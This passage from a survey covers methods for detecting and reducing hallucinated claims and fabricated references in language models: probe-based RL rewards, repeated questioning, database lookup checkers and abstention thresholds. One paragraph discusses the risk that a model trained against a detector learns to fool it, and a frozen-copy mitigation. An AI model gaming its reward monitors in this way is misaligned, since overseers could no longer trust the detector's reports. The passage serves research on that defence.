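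A developer could also use probe scores to change the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma 3 12B and the long-answer prompts from Obeso and colleagues. The process has four steps:

1. Probes find each checkable claim in an answer and estimate the chance that it is false.
2. When the estimate is high, the system opens a separate context and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
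3. Other probes, trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger model with web search, score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores, together with ratings for clarity and relevance.

The full system generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. It produced 58% fewer hallucinated claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its ordinary writing. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

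The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so its 10-point improvement did not come from saying less. It is still far from declining reliably. At the chosen threshold, the monitor caught 56% of hallucinated claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The system corrected 22% of the hallucinations it caught, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

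Training a model against a detector carries a known risk that the model will learn to fool it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't earn reward by changing its own hidden states. After training, the reward probes could still be used to select good corrections, though they acknowledge that longer training might change that. Another weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels both for training the probes and for judging the final answers, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

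The main attraction of the probes is their low cost. Running them over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check every correction with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. The saving is smaller for references, because a database lookup is much cheaper than a large model with web search.

### Asking again

An older approach needs no access to hidden states. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues repeatedly questioned a model about references it had written. With direct questions, they asked whether a title exists and scored the reference by the share of replies containing "yes". Because some chat models lean toward one answer whatever the reference, two of the three versions of the question say that a language model or an assistant produced the reference, and one also lists other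 references for comparison. With indirect questions, they asked several times for a detail, such as the authors, and compared the replies.

Asking a model directly whether a title exists can't catch a false DOI attached to a real title. Asking for the DOI several times could expose the error, unless the model gives the same wrong DOI each time.

Direct questions also worked poorly on long answers in Obeso and colleagues' tests, and fine-tuning two Llama models for the task worked only slightly better than plain prompting.

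### Looking it up

Unlike many facts, a reference can be checked by a program against public records. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared automatic checkers on real and false references of 14 types. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, for a set of papers in which 2% of references are false.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right, if 2% are false |
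|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the DOI works | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, no search | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Rule-based lookup, then Claude for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Checking only whether a DOI works misses most errors, because a working DOI may belong to another paper, fewer than half of the real references in the benchmark have a DOI, and many errors are in other parts of the reference. With database searches, GPT-5.1 caught more false references, but it also flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database covers only part of the literature.

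The two-stage system in the last row performs much better, but Kim and colleagues developed its lookup tool alongside the benchmark and treat the result as an upper limit. If its rates stayed the same in a set where 90% of references are false, about 9% of the references it accepted would be false, compared with 50% in the earlier example.

Models without search also mistook unfamiliar papers for fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of the older papers in the main test.

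#### Identifiers as a separate category

The main results of the abstention trials above don't separate exact identifiers from other answers. The clearest separate figures for identifiers come from lookup systems.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested their checker, CiteTracer, on references with a single altered field. In 200 of them, the altered field was the DOI or preprint number, and the new value either led nowhere or belonged to a different paper. A model would make the same kind of error if it recognised a famous paper but invented its DOI. CiteTracer caught all 200. GPTZero, a commercial checker that examines titles, authors, dates, publishers and web addresses, caught a third of the wrong identifiers in the PDF version of the test.

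CiteTracer first looks in a store of references it has already verified, then follows any links, queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web. It compares what it finds with the reference field by field and stops once it confirms that the reference is real. On the full test of 2,450 references, it correctly identified the type of error, or that there was none, 97.1% of the time. It labelled 3% of the real references as hallucinated and flagged another 2% for human review.

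Li and colleagues also ran it on 957 fabricated references that conference organisers had found in rejected submissions. It labelled 97% as hallucinated and sent the rest for review. The set contains no real references, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. A wrong identifier is among the easiest errors for a lookup to catch, because the correct value is in a public record even if the model never stored it.

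### Searching, or saying less

Internal signals may be more useful for choosing between answers than for choosing between an answer and silence. The decision rule extends to this case. If an alternative reply is worth *v* points, where a right specific answer is worth 1, the model should state the specific from memory only when

*p* > *t* + *v*(1 − *t*)

When *v* is 0, this is the original rule. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, so *t* is 0.75. If the model can give a true but vaguer answer worth 0.4 points, such as the decade instead of the exact date, the threshold rises to 0.85. If it can look up the right answer for a 0.1-point deduction, that option is worth 0.9 points and the threshold rises to 0.975.

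When a search takes that little time and money, the model should search for almost every identifier, and the internal signal hardly matters. The signal is more useful when searches are slow or expensive, and a false alarm then leads to an unnecessary search rather than a lost answer. But it saves the fewest searches on rare facts, because more of them are fabricated. In the example with 1,000 citations, searching only for the flagged ones would take 140 searches and leave 5 errors if 5% were fabricated. If 90% were fabricated, it would take 820 searches and leave 90 errors.

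A model can also learn to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this choice in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They had each model attempt every problem five times, labelled the problem by whether the model succeeded, and used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the label. They scored the choices with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both options and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics, two small Qwen3 models scored 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for a separate probe that read the question.

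Training a model to recognise its limits can damage its ability to solve problems, depending on the method. Reinforcement learning left this ability intact, but fine-tuning the models to output only the label reduced their performance to an average of 34% of its original level on mathematics and 20% on science.

The same approach could teach a model when to search for a fact, but Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science problems. The wording of a maths problem gives clues to its difficulty, but nothing in a request for a DOI indicates whether the model has stored that DOI.

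To give vaguer answers, a system needs a separate signal for each detail. Prasad and colleagues' system comes close to using one, since its retractions name the doubtful claim and leave the rest of the answer in place. A partly correct identifier is useless, so the honest way to be vaguer is to omit it and say where the reader can look it up.
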